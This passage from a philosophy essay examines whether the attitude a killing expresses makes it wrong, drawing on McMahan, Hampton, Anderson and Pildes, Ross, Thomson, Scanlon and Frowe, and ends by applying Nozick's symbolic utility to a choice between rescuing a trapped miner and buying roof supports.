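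Hampton's test has difficulty with this case. The husband doesn't seem to undervalue his wife, and he certainly doesn't think she is worth less than he is. Hampton could reply that diminishment doesn't depend on the husband's opinion of his wife. Her worth as a person entitled her to decide whether to go on living, and he denied that worth by ignoring the entitlement. This reply gets the right verdict, but it forces us to describe a mistake about who should decide as a mistake about how much someone is worth. Kauppinen avoids this because he requires only that the attitude be inappropriate, so we can say that the husband's love was presumptuous without claiming that he undervalued his wife.

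The remaining killer is indifferent. A contractor has arranged to demolish an empty warehouse on Monday morning. A neighbour warns him that a homeless man usually sleeps in the basement. Searching would take until noon, so the contractor goes ahead on time, and the man dies. The contractor has nothing against the man and gains nothing from his death. He passes R in its simple form, since keeping to a schedule is a good reason to demolish a warehouse. He fails R once the amendment about side effects is added, because anyone who cared about the man would have treated the danger to his life as decisive. Hampton can also condemn him, since he put a morning's work above the man's life.

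Hampton's test is harder to apply if no neighbour had warned the contractor and he never thought to check. In the Book of Kells analogy, as Gero presents it, someone denies the book's value by intentionally disregarding what it is entitled to. This contractor didn't intentionally disregard anything, so Hampton would need to explain how he could deny the worth of a person he never thought about. Anderson and Pildes can treat him like the teenagers with the car horn, who failed to notice a reason they should have noticed.

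### Why killings seem equally wrong

The best argument for a regard-based account of killing is that the wrongness of a killing doesn't seem to depend on how much the victim loses. Harm might otherwise explain all three verdicts just as well, since someone dies in each case. McMahan develops this argument in *Killing and Equality* (1995) and returns to the subject in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002).

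McMahan begins with the rival view, which he calls the Harm-Based Account. It holds that, other things being equal, the wrongness of killing varies with the harm to the victim. The main harm of death is the loss of a future. On a simple version, which he calls the Life Comparative Account, the badness of death is the difference in goodness between the longer life someone would have had and the shorter life she actually has. He also thinks we should discount the loss when someone has only weak psychological connections to her future. *The Ethics of Killing* uses this idea to explain how a fetus's death can be less bad than an adult's, even though the fetus loses more good.

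The Harm-Based Account matches most people's views about how wrong it is to kill people and different animals, since a person usually loses more by dying than a dog does, and a dog more than a frog. The account also allows other factors to matter, such as whether the victim consented and whether the killer intended the death.

But people also differ in how much they lose by dying. McMahan imagines soldiers entering a village and wantonly shooting people. One soldier kills Young, who is 20. Another kills Old, who is 90 and had only a few weeks to live. Most people think the two killings are equally wrong, though killing Young would be far worse if wrongness varied with harm. They think the same about killing a rich person and a poor one, or someone cheerful and gifted and someone who is neither, even if one would have had a much better future.

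McMahan later named this judgement the Equal Wrongness Thesis. Karhu explains in *Not All Killings Are Equally Wrong* that one act is more wrong than another, in the relevant sense, if the moral objection to it would be harder to outweigh. The thesis applies only to killing persons. It sets aside differences such as whether the victim consented, whether the killer had a special obligation to her, and whether her death was a means or a side effect.

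McMahan considers whether we see that the soldiers are equally vicious and mistakenly infer that their acts are equally wrong. We might make this mistake about two thieves who each expect to steal something worth $1,000, if one of them gets away with something worth only a dollar. To test this, McMahan changes the soldiers' motives. The one who kills Young now enjoys it, while the one who kills Old is revolted and does it only to avoid ridicule from the others. We think less badly of Old's killer, who has also done less harm, but McMahan still finds the acts equally wrong.

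Defenders of the Harm-Based Account also can't argue that both crimes are so terrible that we overlook the difference between them. On their account, killing Old isn't a terrible crime, because he lost only a few weeks.

A defender of the Harm-Based Account might add that if we could stop only one of the soldiers, we should save Young. McMahan agrees, but replies that we prevent wrongs mainly because of their consequences. Suppose we can stop either a terrorist bomb that would kill fifty people, or an accidental gas explosion that would kill fifty others and slightly injure a few more. It is reasonable to stop the gas explosion, even though only the bombing would be a wrong.

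In his own explanation, McMahan separates two things we might mean by the value of a life. One is how good the life is for the person living it, which differs from person to person and determines how bad her death is. The other is the worth of the person herself, which doesn't depend on how well her life goes. He suggests that killing people is wrong because of this worth. He thinks it rests on capacities such as rationality and autonomy, which some people have to a greater degree than others. To avoid the conclusion that it is worse to kill clever people, he proposes a threshold above which everyone has equal worth.

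He calls the result the Two-Tiered Account. Below the threshold, the wrongness of killing depends on harm, so it is worse to kill a young dog than a decrepit one. Above it, killing is wrong because it violates a requirement of respect, and is equally wrong whoever the victim is. Hampton would agree about people, because she starts from the view that they have equal worth.

Harm still matters in some cases involving people. McMahan notes that a soldier who inflicts an hour of agony does something worse than one who inflicts ten minutes of moderate pain, though both fail to respect their victims. Harm also matters when circumstances make killing someone permissible. If a bystander can save hundreds of people only by diverting a runaway train toward either Young or Old, diverting it toward Old seems better. McMahan admits he cannot explain why respect sometimes makes the amount of harm irrelevant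 and sometimes doesn't.

Karhu argues that killings are not equally wrong after all. The argument compares killing people with knocking them unconscious:

1. Killing someone a month before she would have died anyway is as wrong as knocking her unconscious for the last month of her life.
2. Knocking her unconscious for that month is no better or worse than doing the same to someone for a month in middle age.
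3. If all killings are equally wrong, killing someone with a month to live is as wrong as killing someone with fifty good years left.
4. So if all killings are equally wrong, killing someone with fifty good years left is no worse than knocking someone unconscious for a month. That is absurd.

The second step is the most open to doubt. A woman who loses a month to unconsciousness in middle age wakes up and carries on with her life, while one who loses her last month never experiences anything again. Karhu allows that ending someone's experiences for good might be an especially serious offence, but tries to show that the timing of the unconsciousness makes no difference.

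Even if this reply to Karhu works, a harm theorist can use it too. If losing consciousness forever is a great harm in itself, then Old suffers that harm as much as Young does. This would explain why killing Old is a serious wrong, but not why it is as wrong as killing Young, who also loses several decades of life. The argument for a regard-based account therefore depends on whether the two killings are equally wrong or only nearly so.

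McMahan's account also differs from an expressive theory. He thinks that killing a person violates a requirement to respect her because of what she is. He does not tie this to the killer's attitude, and his two soldiers have very different attitudes. If an act's wrongness depended on how nasty the killer's feelings were, the soldier who enjoyed himself would have done the greater wrong. Anderson and Pildes can avoid this result because they look at reasons. One soldier treated his own enjoyment as a reason to kill, and the other treated avoiding ridicule as one. Both gave far too little weight to another person's life, whatever they felt about taking it.

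### Whether the death or the insult makes murder wrong

A murder victim's family grieves because she is dead, and it would be strange if they mainly objected to the killer's low opinion of her. McMahan says this thought supports the Harm-Based Account, since we expect the wrongness of killing to have something to do with the victim's death. Hampton's language about messages and symbols can make her theory sound especially misguided, as if a murderer's offence were an insult.

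Anderson and Pildes reply that consequences matter because people matter. Nobody would have a reason to consider the aunt's interests if she herself did not matter. On this view, the nephew's contempt for his aunt consists in his treating her death as acceptable if it gets him her house, and is not a further wrong on top of her death.

This shows that an expressive theory doesn't ignore death, but not that the attitude makes murder wrong. A harm theorist can agree that people are worth caring about and still say that murder is wrong because it kills them. As with tax evasion, a critic may also suspect that we call the attitude improper only because we already think the act is wrong.

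To choose between the explanations, we need cases that involve death or disregard but not both. A would-be murderer whose gun jams has still done something seriously wrong. If a careful driver kills a child who runs out from behind a van, most people would not say that the driver has wronged her. The regard-based account seems to fit both cases, but the Harm-Based Account can be revised to fit them too. McMahan notes that it can handle failed attempts if it counts the harm that the killer intended or expected, and the same change would clear the careful driver. The cases therefore refute only the crude view that an act is wrong because someone actually dies.

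Anderson and Pildes's reply is also in tension with the argument from equal wrongness. If the nephew's disregard consists in what he was willing to let his aunt lose, then someone who kills a 20-year-old seems to show more disregard than someone who kills a 90-year-old. An expressive theorist who holds that the killings are equally wrong needs a kind of regard that doesn't depend on how much life the victim has left. The theorist could say that every person has the same claim to live out her own life, however short, and that both killers ignored it. The amount of life at stake could still matter when someone has to choose which of two people to save.

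### Whether the idea of expression adds anything

Blackburn's question, "Why bother?", also applies to murder, since every other moral theory already condemns it. Strudler answers consequentialists with cases like the segregation judge. Kantians are closer rivals because they also demand respect for persons. Strudler replies that Kantian theory doesn't explain how society contributes to stigma, for example how a country's racist history contributes to the stigma of separating schools by race.

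That reply is less useful when it comes to murder, because a nephew who poisons his aunt shows the same disregard for her in any country. McMahan explains the wrongness of killing through respect without mentioning expression. But he also says that we have to work out what respect requires by starting from our judgements about particular cases, not from the concept of respect. R offers a more direct method, which is to examine what the agent treated as a reason and ask whether someone who respected the victim would have done the same. Anderson and Pildes think their view makes sense of much of what we already do when we judge one another, and they don't present it as a radically new theory of morality.

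The tension that Strudler admits between the agent's mind and the public meaning of her act also arises in cases of killing. A stranger who hears about the husband might assume that he wanted to be rid of his wife, when he was devoted to her. Strudler answers that an act can reveal something about a person without revealing much. It might show, for example, that she was lazy or negligent, but not that she was contemptuous. We can likewise say that the husband's act reveals presumption without claiming that it reveals anything more.

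In *Expressing Doubts About Expressivism* (2005), the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd argues mainly against the theory that punishment should contradict the message of the crime, but her objections also affect expressive theories of wrongdoing. She argues that most criminals aren't sending a message, since murderers and rapists usually want "to kill and rape, not to talk". An expressive theorist can accept this, because expression doesn't require an intention to communicate.

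Hurd then considers what else could give a crime its meaning. If its audience decides what it means, a gang may admire a killing that the victim's community sees as contemptuous, and we have no way to choose between the two interpretations. Conventions don't settle a crime's meaning either. A man who pulls out a chair for a woman follows some conventions that honour her and others that demean her, and there are hardly any conventions about the meaning of arson or mail fraud.

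When Hurd tries to state the meaning of particular crimes herself, she keeps arriving at "disrespect for the victim". But if rape and petty theft have the same meaning, a theory that relies on meaning seems to imply they deserve the same punishment. She also imagines a drunk driver who takes a blind curve dangerously but hits nobody, and asks what false proposition we could attribute to him that we would not also attribute to a mugger or a tax evader.

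R gives a more specific answer than "disrespect". A petty thief treats a little money as reason enough to take someone's property. A rapist treats his own gratification or power as reason enough to violate another person's body. The drunk driver treats getting home as reason enough to endanger anyone coming the other way. Some of these failures of regard are much worse than others, but an expressive theorist can't rank wrongs by looking at attitudes alone. To see that the rapist's failure is worse than the thief's, we have to know that people's control over their own bodies matters more than small sums of money.

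Hurd also objects to theories on which a crime means whatever a rational person would have meant by it. She argues that under such theories we would punish people "for the hypothetical and not for the real". Kauppinen answers a similar objection that Hurd made in an earlier article with Michael Moore. He says it is a real fact about the deed that someone who knew the circumstances would reasonably take it to be disrespectful. Whether the agent is to blame is a separate issue, and she may have an excuse if she did not realise how her act would look.

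Kauppinen's reply protects people from unfair blame, but it still allows an act to be wrong because of an attitude the agent never had. We can avoid this by judging people on the reasons they actually acted on. The contractor who ignored his neighbour's warning treated a morning's work as more important than a man's life, and we don't need to imagine an observer to see what was wrong with that.

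## Deciding whether the attitude makes the act wrong or only the agent blameworthy

A critic could say that the demolition was wrong simply because there was probably a man in the basement, and that the contractor's indifference only shows what sort of person he is. This is the main objection to expressive theories. Its defenders hold that whether an act is permissible depends on the reasons for and against it, which are mostly facts about the people it affects and what it will do to them. On their view, the agent's attitude matters when we decide whether to blame her or trust her again.

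Philosophers have mostly argued about this by asking whether an agent's intentions affect what she may do. The traditional view that they do comes from the doctrine of double effect. According to McMahan's *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009), the doctrine permits people to cause bad effects, even the deaths of innocent people, if those effects are unavoidable and proportionate side effects of pursuing a good end. It doesn't permit them to aim at those deaths, either as a goal or as a means. Most moral philosophers once agreed that intention matters in this way, but by 2009 McMahan thought that double effect had probably become a minority position. As an editor of *Ethics*, he had seen younger philosophers dismiss it in a footnote. This dispute matters to expressive theorists because, if aiming at a child's death makes no difference to whether an act is permissible, it is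 hard to see how contempt for the child could.

### Whether we can choose our motives

The British philosopher W. D. Ross argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that our duties concern what we do and never the motives we do it from. Crisp, in *The Right and the Morally Good*, goes through the argument paragraph by paragraph. Its main steps are these:

1. If I ought to do something here and now, then I can do it.
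2. I cannot produce a motive in myself at a moment's notice by choosing to have it.
3. So it cannot be my duty to act here and now from a particular motive.

Ross accepted that we have a duty to cultivate good motives over time. He proposed using "act" for the thing done and "action" for the doing of it from a certain motive. He called acts right or wrong and actions morally good or bad, so doing a right act can be a morally bad action. In a later lecture, *The General Nature of What Is Right*, he considers a man who repays a debt to tempt his creditor into reckless speculation. Ross holds that the man has done his duty to repay, however little moral worth there was in his doing it, even though it seems natural to say that he has not done what he ought.

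Crisp objects that the argument covers only motives I don't have. If I already care about my friend, I can act out of concern for her, and perhaps I ought to. Ross discusses this possibility in the lecture, using a case in which I want to help one person and injure another, and can act on either wish. He agrees that I should do the helpful act, but thinks it is my duty because I believe it will help, not because I would be acting out of love.

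Expressive theorists can also point out that avoiding a bad motive is often easier than producing a good one. I may be unable to make myself love my neighbour, but I can notice that I am about to play a cruel joke on him out of spite, and stop. Nye (2013) makes a similar point in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*. He imagines that you are about to save five drowning swimmers instead of your rival, partly because you want him to die. You then learn that a group of mind-readers will kill six other people if you let him die with that intention. You can't simply decide to stop having the intention, but you can try to change it, or save your rival instead. Ross's argument therefore leaves room for a duty not to let ourselves act out of contempt.

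A duty not to act out of spite makes sense only when we are free not to act. A neighbour can give up a spiteful joke, but a debtor who would repay a loan out of spite would still wrong his creditor by keeping the money. Nye doesn't think our intentions affect our moral reasons. He argues that giving them this importance is narcissistic, because it puts the purity of our own hearts above other people's welfare. The charge seems fair against someone who leaves five people to drown because she would be saving them out of spite for a sixth.

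### Whether to look inward before acting

Ross also argued that people trying to work out their duty think about the promises they have made and how their choices will affect others. Examining their motives may help them catch themselves rationalising, but they can't determine their duty that way.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson based an influential argument against double effect on a similar observation. McMahan presents it with two pilots fighting in a just war. Each drops the same bombs on a military facility, destroying it along with the children's hospital next door. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber wants to kill the children to frighten the enemy government into surrendering, and he bombs the facility only because that will cause a large enough explosion. Suppose a pilot asks us whether he may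 drop the bombs, and we tell him that it depends on what he would be intending. Thomson calls this a "queer performance". She doubts that anyone really thinks the pilot should decide by "looking inward". In her view, whether he may drop the bombs depends on the facts about the world, which are the same for both pilots.

McMahan replies that a conscientious pilot usually has no settled intention to inspect, since what he intends will depend on what he concludes he may do. The terror bomber does have a settled plan, and he might want to know whether he is permitted to drop the bombs to frighten the enemy. Thomson would agree that frightening the enemy cannot justify killing children, so we can tell him that he may not act on his plan without asking him to examine his intentions. Thomson could still insist that this doesn't settle whether he may drop the bombs, since the tactical bomber is permitted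 to drop his.

Thomson's argument is weaker against an expressive theory based on the agent's reasons. A driver who wonders whether his deadline is a good enough reason to speed past a school is thinking about the deadline and the children, not about his own feelings. But Thomson could use this example too. If he should be thinking about the danger to the children, then that danger, not his attitude, seems to make speeding wrong.

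Frances Kamm supports Thomson by considering the victims. If the tactical bomber may drop his bombs, the children will die either way, and Kamm believes they have no right to be spared by the terror bomber merely because his intention is bad. McMahan tests this with a case he calls the Altruistic Killer. An enemy is about to murder an innocent man. You could save him only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, so you may let him die. You then realise that his organs could save several other people, but that the enemy might damage them. To protect the organs, you shoot the innocent man in the head yourself and accept the broken bones.

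It seems wrong to kill the man even though he would have died at the same time anyway. Thomson and Kamm accept that killing is often worse than letting die, so they can't easily dismiss a moral distinction just because it makes no difference to what the victim suffers. McMahan, following Warren Quinn, suggests that people may likewise have a stronger right not to be killed as a means than not to be killed as a side effect. This is a good reply to Thomson and Kamm, but it won't persuade a consequentialist, who can reject both distinctions.

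### Meaning as distinct from permissibility

Scanlon objects in *Intention and Permissibility* that nobody has satisfactorily explained why it should matter whether an agent intends a consequence or merely foresees it, though he admits that he found the double effect explanation immediately appealing. The distinction also seems to give the wrong answer in Thomson's Loop case. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and you can turn it onto a side track where one person is standing. The side track loops back toward the five, so they will survive only if the trolley hits the one person and stops. Turning the trolley seems permissible, even though you need it to hit him.

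In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon tries to explain why double effect is appealing. He argues that we use moral principles both to identify the considerations for and against an act when we deliberate and to assess how someone made her decision when we criticise her. Someone may act permissibly while caring about none of the considerations that make her act permissible. Her reasons then give the act a different meaning for other people, who may resent her or end a friendship over it, though she did nothing impermissible. Scanlon thinks that defenders of double effect mistake a criticism of the terror bomber's thinking for a reason against the bombing. He would decide whether an attack is permissible by asking what justifies it, such as the fact that it will destroy something of military value.

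Scanlon accepts that an act's meaning sometimes affects whether it is permissible. An agent's reasons may be evidence of what she will do next, which can affect whether she should go ahead. Some relationships and practices also entitle us to have others act, or not act, for certain reasons. McMahan notes that almost everyone accepts exceptions of this sort. For instance, if you have promised to do something only with a certain intention, you may not do it with another. The disagreement is about how many acts are like this.

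### A right act done from contempt, and a harmful act done with respect

Suppose a doctor who despises homeless people gives a homeless man with pneumonia the correct antibiotic because she wants him off her ward. If she threw the tablets onto his bed, that further act would be wrong, but let's assume she hides her contempt perfectly. The strong form of the expressive theory seems to imply that she acted wrongly in treating him, which is hard to believe.

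In the weak form, her contempt counts against the act but the man's need outweighs it. Even this seems slightly off, because what counts against an act normally gives the agent a reason to consider not doing it, and the doctor has no reason to consider leaving her patient untreated. At most she has a reason to ask a colleague to take over. An expressive theorist would do better to say that the treatment was right but that the doctor still failed to give the man the regard he was due. Anderson and Pildes reach a similar verdict about the contagious daughter, who should stay away, but for a different reason.

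In a case of the opposite kind, a surgeon secretly kills a healthy patient so that his organs can save five others. She would have given her own organs if they had been suitable, and she takes great care to make his death painless. Most people think she does something terribly wrong. If she respects her patient as much as she seems to, her attitude can't explain why the act is wrong.

The expressive theorist will probably answer that the surgeon doesn't fully respect the patient, because she took it upon herself to decide what should happen to his body. That sounds right, and it resembles what we said about the husband who killed his wife out of love. But we reach this conclusion by thinking about what the surgeon had no right to do, since nothing else about her suggests a lack of respect.

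### Acts with their reasons built in

One reply to the objection is that we cannot identify an act without the agent's reason for it. Anderson and Pildes's rule R, for example, treats visiting your mother to comfort her separately from visiting her to get into her will. If these are different acts, one may be wrong and the other right. Similarly, Seth Lazar claims that the risk someone takes of killing an innocent person makes the act itself worse, not only the agent.

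This is partly a dispute about words. Crisp observes that Ross's distinction between act and action repeats his distinction between rightness and moral goodness. Ross leaves motives out of his description of an act, so they don't affect whether it is right. Anderson and Pildes include the agent's reasons in the description, so on their view those reasons can matter to whether the act is right. But changing the description doesn't change what the doctor should do about the antibiotic, or whether a bystander should stop her from giving it.

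Discrimination is a better case for the expressive theorist. An employer has one job to offer and two equally good applicants, so she may choose between them by tossing a coin. If she instead rejects one of them because he is black, she wrongs him, even though losing the toss would also have left him without the job. Unlike the doctor, she could easily have acted otherwise, since nothing obliged her to choose the other applicant.

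A critic might say that she wronged him by denying him a fair chance. She did, but we can't explain why it was unfair without mentioning her reason. He would have been no better off if he had lost a coin toss. The critic might instead blame the wider practice of racial discrimination, which has excluded people from jobs for generations. That practice helps explain why this kind of rejection is so serious, but her decision is part of it because of her reason. Scanlon accepts that an agent's reasons can affect permissibility in cases of discrimination.

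Betrayal is similar. An informer befriends a trade unionist and visits her every week, bringing groceries and asking after her children, so that he can report on her to her employer. When she finds out, she will probably feel betrayed by the visits as well as the reports. The critic can attribute this to deception, since the informer let her believe that he liked her. But the visits were deceptive only because of how he regarded her, so his attitude helped to make them wrong, even though he tried to hide it.

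These cases show that attitudes can affect permissibility, though mainly where a person is free to act otherwise and others have a claim that the person act, or not act, toward them for certain reasons. It is less clear whether killing is like this, because a murder victim's main claim seems to be that nobody kill her, whatever their reasons.

### Killing someone as a means

Helen Frowe makes an expressive claim about one kind of killing in *Defensive Killing* (2014). Her larger subject is whether you may kill someone who threatens your life through no fault of his own, such as a drugged and indoctrinated child soldier. She thinks that you often may, but that you may not kill an innocent bystander to save yourself. She explains the difference with a distinction from Quinn. In an exploitative killing, the killer benefits from the victim's presence, as when he uses her body as a shield. In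 an eliminative killing, he removes a threat or obstacle that the victim presents, and would have been just as well off if she had never been there.

McMahan (2018), in *Nonresponsible Killers*, quotes Frowe's view that exploitative killing is wrong because it manifests an abhorrent attitude, "the attitude that the innocent person is a tool". McMahan agrees that it is especially objectionable to use someone in a way that harms her, but he rejects Frowe's explanation because a person could regard others as tools and never act on it. That attitude would be a fault in him, but using someone harmfully without her consent is much more objectionable.

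This criticism doesn't refute Frowe, since she objects to killings that manifest the attitude, not to the attitude by itself. Her objection doesn't cover a man who privately thinks of his neighbours as spare parts but kills no one. But if McMahan is right that the real offence is using someone harmfully, the attitude may add nothing to the wrongness of the act and only indicate what sort of person would do it.

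McMahan's other criticism is more damaging. He borrows Derek Parfit's distinction between treating someone as a means and treating her merely as a means. A killer might use an innocent person's death to save a great many others, but be unwilling to kill her to save only a few, and accept a substantial cost to himself so that she dies painlessly. He uses her, but he also treats her as someone who matters. Frowe accepts that such a killing can be justified if it saves enough people. If it saved slightly too few, it would presumably be wrong, although the killer's attitude might be just as respectful. The expressive theorist could answer that the act treats the victim as a tool, whatever the killer thinks of her, but then "the attitude" seems to be just another name for using her.

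Some wrongful killings don't involve using anyone. In another of McMahan's cases, a murderer is chasing you and your only escape is across a narrow, wobbly bridge. An innocent hiker is standing on it, so you shake her off to clear the way, and she dies. You would have been better off if she had stayed at home, so you haven't used her. McMahan still thinks killing her is wrong.

A broader expressive theory might say that you put your own life above the hiker's. But you would also do that if you were both drowning and you kept your own lifebelt, which most people would think permissible. You could value her life just as much in both cases. The difference is that she had a claim against your throwing her off a bridge but no claim to your lifebelt.

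### Whether disrespect comes before wrongness

The hiker's case illustrates the circularity objection, which starts from the premise that an act disrespects someone only if it denies her something she is owed. Taking a stranger's car without asking is disrespectful, but refusing to lend her yours isn't, because she has no claim to it. We therefore need to know what others owe her before we can tell whether an act disrespects her. But if the act denies her something they owe her, it already wrongs her for that reason, so its disrespectfulness can't explain why it does.

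Parts of this objection came up earlier, in the discussions of tax evasion and Vogt's account of rights. The objection is more serious for some versions of the theory than for others.

Hampton's account is the most vulnerable to the charge of circularity. On her account, we can tell that a murderer denies his victim's worth only by seeing that he has violated her entitlements, and that violation seems to be enough to make the murder wrong. Hampton can reply that the victim's worth explains both the entitlements and the wrong. This avoids the circle, but the killer's false representation of that worth then looks like a further offence rather than what makes the murder wrong. Her theory might still explain why crimes offend victims as well as causing them loss, and why punishment should respond to that offence.

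Anderson and Pildes avoid this circularity because they begin with how much people should count in one another's decisions. We can see that a man's life should have counted for more than the contractor's schedule without first deciding that the demolition was wrong. But Thomson's objection applies here too. If the man's life was the weightier reason, the contractor should have delayed the demolition, and we can say so without mentioning the contractor's attitude. Their theory may therefore be unnecessary in cases like this one.

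Kauppinen can escape it in a different way, because some attitudes are bad whatever they lead to. Someone who hates his neighbour and wants her to suffer for its own sake has an unfitting attitude toward her even if he never touches her. We can recognise that without knowing what she is owed. Kauppinen's view is therefore more promising for hate crimes than for the case of the contractor, who bore the homeless man no ill will.

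Defenders of the weak form can also answer the objection directly in cases of insult and discrimination. Someone who spits at your feet denies you only the freedom from that sort of contempt that you are owed. His duty to you concerns what he expresses, so there is no more basic wrong for the contempt to depend on. Defenders of the strong form need to show that every wrong is like this, and killing seems an especially difficult case.

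### How people judge acts and characters

Psychologists have studied whether ordinary people distinguish between a bad act and a bad person. In *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms* (2011), Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier asked why fairly harmless behaviour can cause so much outrage. For example, the head of Merrill Lynch drew more anger for buying $28,000 office curtains than for receiving $83.1 million in a year.

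In one study, 68 undergraduates read about two men who discover that their girlfriends have been unfaithful. One beats up his girlfriend, and the other beats up his girlfriend's cat. Participants compared the men on seven-point scales, where scores below 4 meant the man who beat the woman was worse and scores above 4 meant the man who beat the cat was worse. The average was 3.04 when they judged whose act was more immoral, but 4.47 when they judged character, for instance who was more sadistic or less empathic. On average, then, they thought beating the woman was the worse act but the man who beat the cat was the worse person. Participants also thought cat-beating was rarer, but this did not explain why the two judgments differed.

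In a supplement, Tannenbaum and colleagues report that 52 of the 68 participants judged the cat-beater more harshly on his character than on his act. Only 21 ranked the two men in opposite orders on act and character, and all 21 thought the woman-beater's act was worse but the cat-beater's character was worse.

A second study tested whether the split arose only because people were comparing the two men side by side. Each of 273 adults read about just one of the men and rated either his act or his character from 0 to 100, with higher scores being worse. The averages were as follows.

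| | Beat his girlfriend | Beat her cat |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 79.98 | 73.03 |
| Character | 51.03 | 61.42 |

In the last study, 81 adults chose between two candidates to run a company. One wanted a salary of $2 million, and the other wanted $1 million plus a $40,000 signing bonus. When the bonus was cash, people preferred the cheaper candidate. When it was a marble table, they preferred the more expensive one, and this preference was stronger if the table had the candidate's portrait carved into it. This shows that people care about what a request reveals, but they were deciding whom to hire, not whether anyone had acted wrongly.

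Other researchers have repeated the central finding. Giner-Sorolla and Chapman (2017), in *Beyond Purity*, registered their plan in advance and ran the first study again with 87 Americans. The split appeared again, but the men were closer together, with averages of 3.43 for the act and 4.31 for character. Schweinsberg, Madan and colleagues (2015), in *The Pipeline Project*, had 25 research groups repeat ten unpublished studies by Uhlmann and his collaborators. In one of them, participants thought that a medical researcher who experiments on animals does more praiseworthy things than a pet groomer but is a worse person. This was among the six findings that held up on every test. The original team had chosen the groups, but each finding was tested on at least 1,542 people.

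The results suggest that most people don't hold the strong form of the expressive theory. If they judged an act's wrongness only by the attitude it revealed, we would expect them to think it worse to beat the cat than the woman. The results are compatible with the weak form, on which the woman's greater claim to protection could outweigh the cat-beater's greater cruelty. Because the two acts have different victims, the study can't show whether a bad attitude makes an act worse when everything else is the same.

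Other experiments come closer to that question. *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences* reports that people blamed bad agents slightly more than good ones for the same choices. *Moral contamination* finds that an agent's history affects how people judge his good deeds but not his bad ones. Both concern the agent's general character, which may be unrelated to what he expressed on a particular occasion.

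Tannenbaum and colleagues' questions also don't match the philosophers' distinction. To measure judgments of the act in their second study, they asked how immoral and blameworthy it was and how much punishment it deserved, but Ross or Scanlon would say that blame depends partly on the agent's motives. Even a perfectly worded survey would show only what people believe about wrongness, and they may be mistaken. Researchers might learn more by describing two employers who reject the same applicant, one on the toss of a coin and the other because he is black, and asking whether each of them did anything wrong.

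## Weighing what an act symbolises against lives saved or lost

Suppose a roof fall has trapped a miner, and the district has $3 million left in its safety budget. It can spend the money on digging him out, or on new roof supports for its other mines, which engineers expect to prevent five deaths over the next ten years. If only the number of lives saved matters, the district should buy the supports. But many people feel that it should dig, perhaps because leaving a man to die when we could reach him seems to show that we don't really care about human life. On the weak form of the expressive theory, what an act expresses can count for or against it. The question here is whether it can count for as much as the four additional lives the supports would be expected to save.

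### Nozick's symbolic utility

The best-known way of including an act's symbolism in a decision comes from Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, two lectures that became the opening chapters of *The Nature of Rationality*. One of his examples is a compulsive hand-washer, for whom washing symbolises getting rid of guilt. This symbolism explains his behaviour only if he values being free of guilt and some of that value carries over to the washing. Nozick calls the value that carries over symbolic utility. He thinks it also helps explain why people fought duels to maintain their honour, and why voters may keep supporting a policy that symbolises helping the poor despite strong evidence that it doesn't help them.

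Nozick also considers a slightly different account, on which a symbolic act has value for a person because it lets him express an attitude. This would explain why most people don't wash all day, since expressing an attitude may matter less to someone who has just done it. But it implies that if the district had dug out another miner last month, it would have less need to express its concern now, although the man underground needs help just as badly.

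Nozick's full formula for the value of a decision adds symbolic utility to two measures that decision theorists already used:

DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A) + Ws × SU(A)

- DV(A) is the decision-value of act A. A rational person chooses the act with the highest decision-value.
- CEU(A) is causal expected utility. It adds up the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by a probability that reflects how far A would bring it about.
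- EEU(A) is evidential expected utility. It is the same sum, but it uses the probability of each outcome given that the person does A, whether or not A would cause it.
- SU(A) is symbolic utility, the utility that A gets from what it symbolises.
- Wc, We and Ws are the weights that the person gives to the three measures.

Causal and evidential expected utility usually agree, but they can differ. Imagine a gene that inclines people toward a certain career and also gives them a disease. Choosing the career lowers your evidential expected utility because it is evidence that you have the gene, but it doesn't lower your causal expected utility because the choice doesn't cause the disease.

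Nozick combines the measures because he thinks no single one is adequate. He argues from Newcomb's Problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both it and a second box containing $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential reasoning favours taking one box, since people who do so almost always get the million. Causal reasoning favours taking both, since the predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and each dollar is worth the same to you, evidential reasoning favours taking one box until the second contains $980,000. But Nozick observes that few people who take one box would still be comfortable doing so if the second contained $900,000, and that few who take both would still do so if it contained only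 $1. He concludes that both kinds of reasoning have some legitimate force. He doesn't say how much weight each measure should get, and he allows that the weights may differ from one kind of decision to another.

Symbolic utility needs its own term partly because it may not shrink in proportion to probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving a life has a tenth of the causal expected utility of saving it for certain, but Nozick denies that it must have a tenth of the symbolic utility. An act with so small a chance of success may not symbolise the goal at all, and he leaves open whether, for some goals, an act can have the goal's full utility even when success is uncertain. Taking a risk can also symbolise something else, such as courage or foolhardiness. Certainty seems to have symbolic value too, since raising a chance from 0.9 to 1 matters more to people than raising it from 0.8 to 0.9. Nozick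 says something similar about eliminating the last instance of an evil, which may explain why bringing the last trapped miner to the surface means so much.

### How much the rescue would have to symbolise

To apply the formula to the mine, let one unit of utility be one life saved, and suppose that digging is certain to succeed. Nozick suggests that the evidential term should perhaps count only what the causal term leaves out, which in this case is nothing. If we set the causal weight at 1, the decision-values are:

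- Dig: 1 + Ws × SU(dig)
- Buy supports: 5 + Ws × SU(supports)

Digging ranks higher only if its symbolic advantage, multiplied by Ws, is more than 4. Suppose the rescue has a symbolic utility of 10 and the supports have 2, since buying them also shows some concern for miners. The difference is 8, so Ws must be more than 0.5. The more deaths the supports would prevent, the higher Ws must be for digging to rank higher.

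| Deaths the supports would prevent | Lives the symbolism must outweigh | Ws must be more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 21 | 20 | 2.5 |

The figure of 10 is invented, but we can't make it as large as we like. Nozick assumes that an act's symbolic utility is never greater than the utility of whatever it symbolises. If the rescue stands only for saving a life, its symbolic utility is at most 1. To reach 10, it must stand for something with a utility of at least 10, such as a community that never abandons anyone. The district would then have to decide whether symbolising such a community is worth the deaths of four more of its residents.

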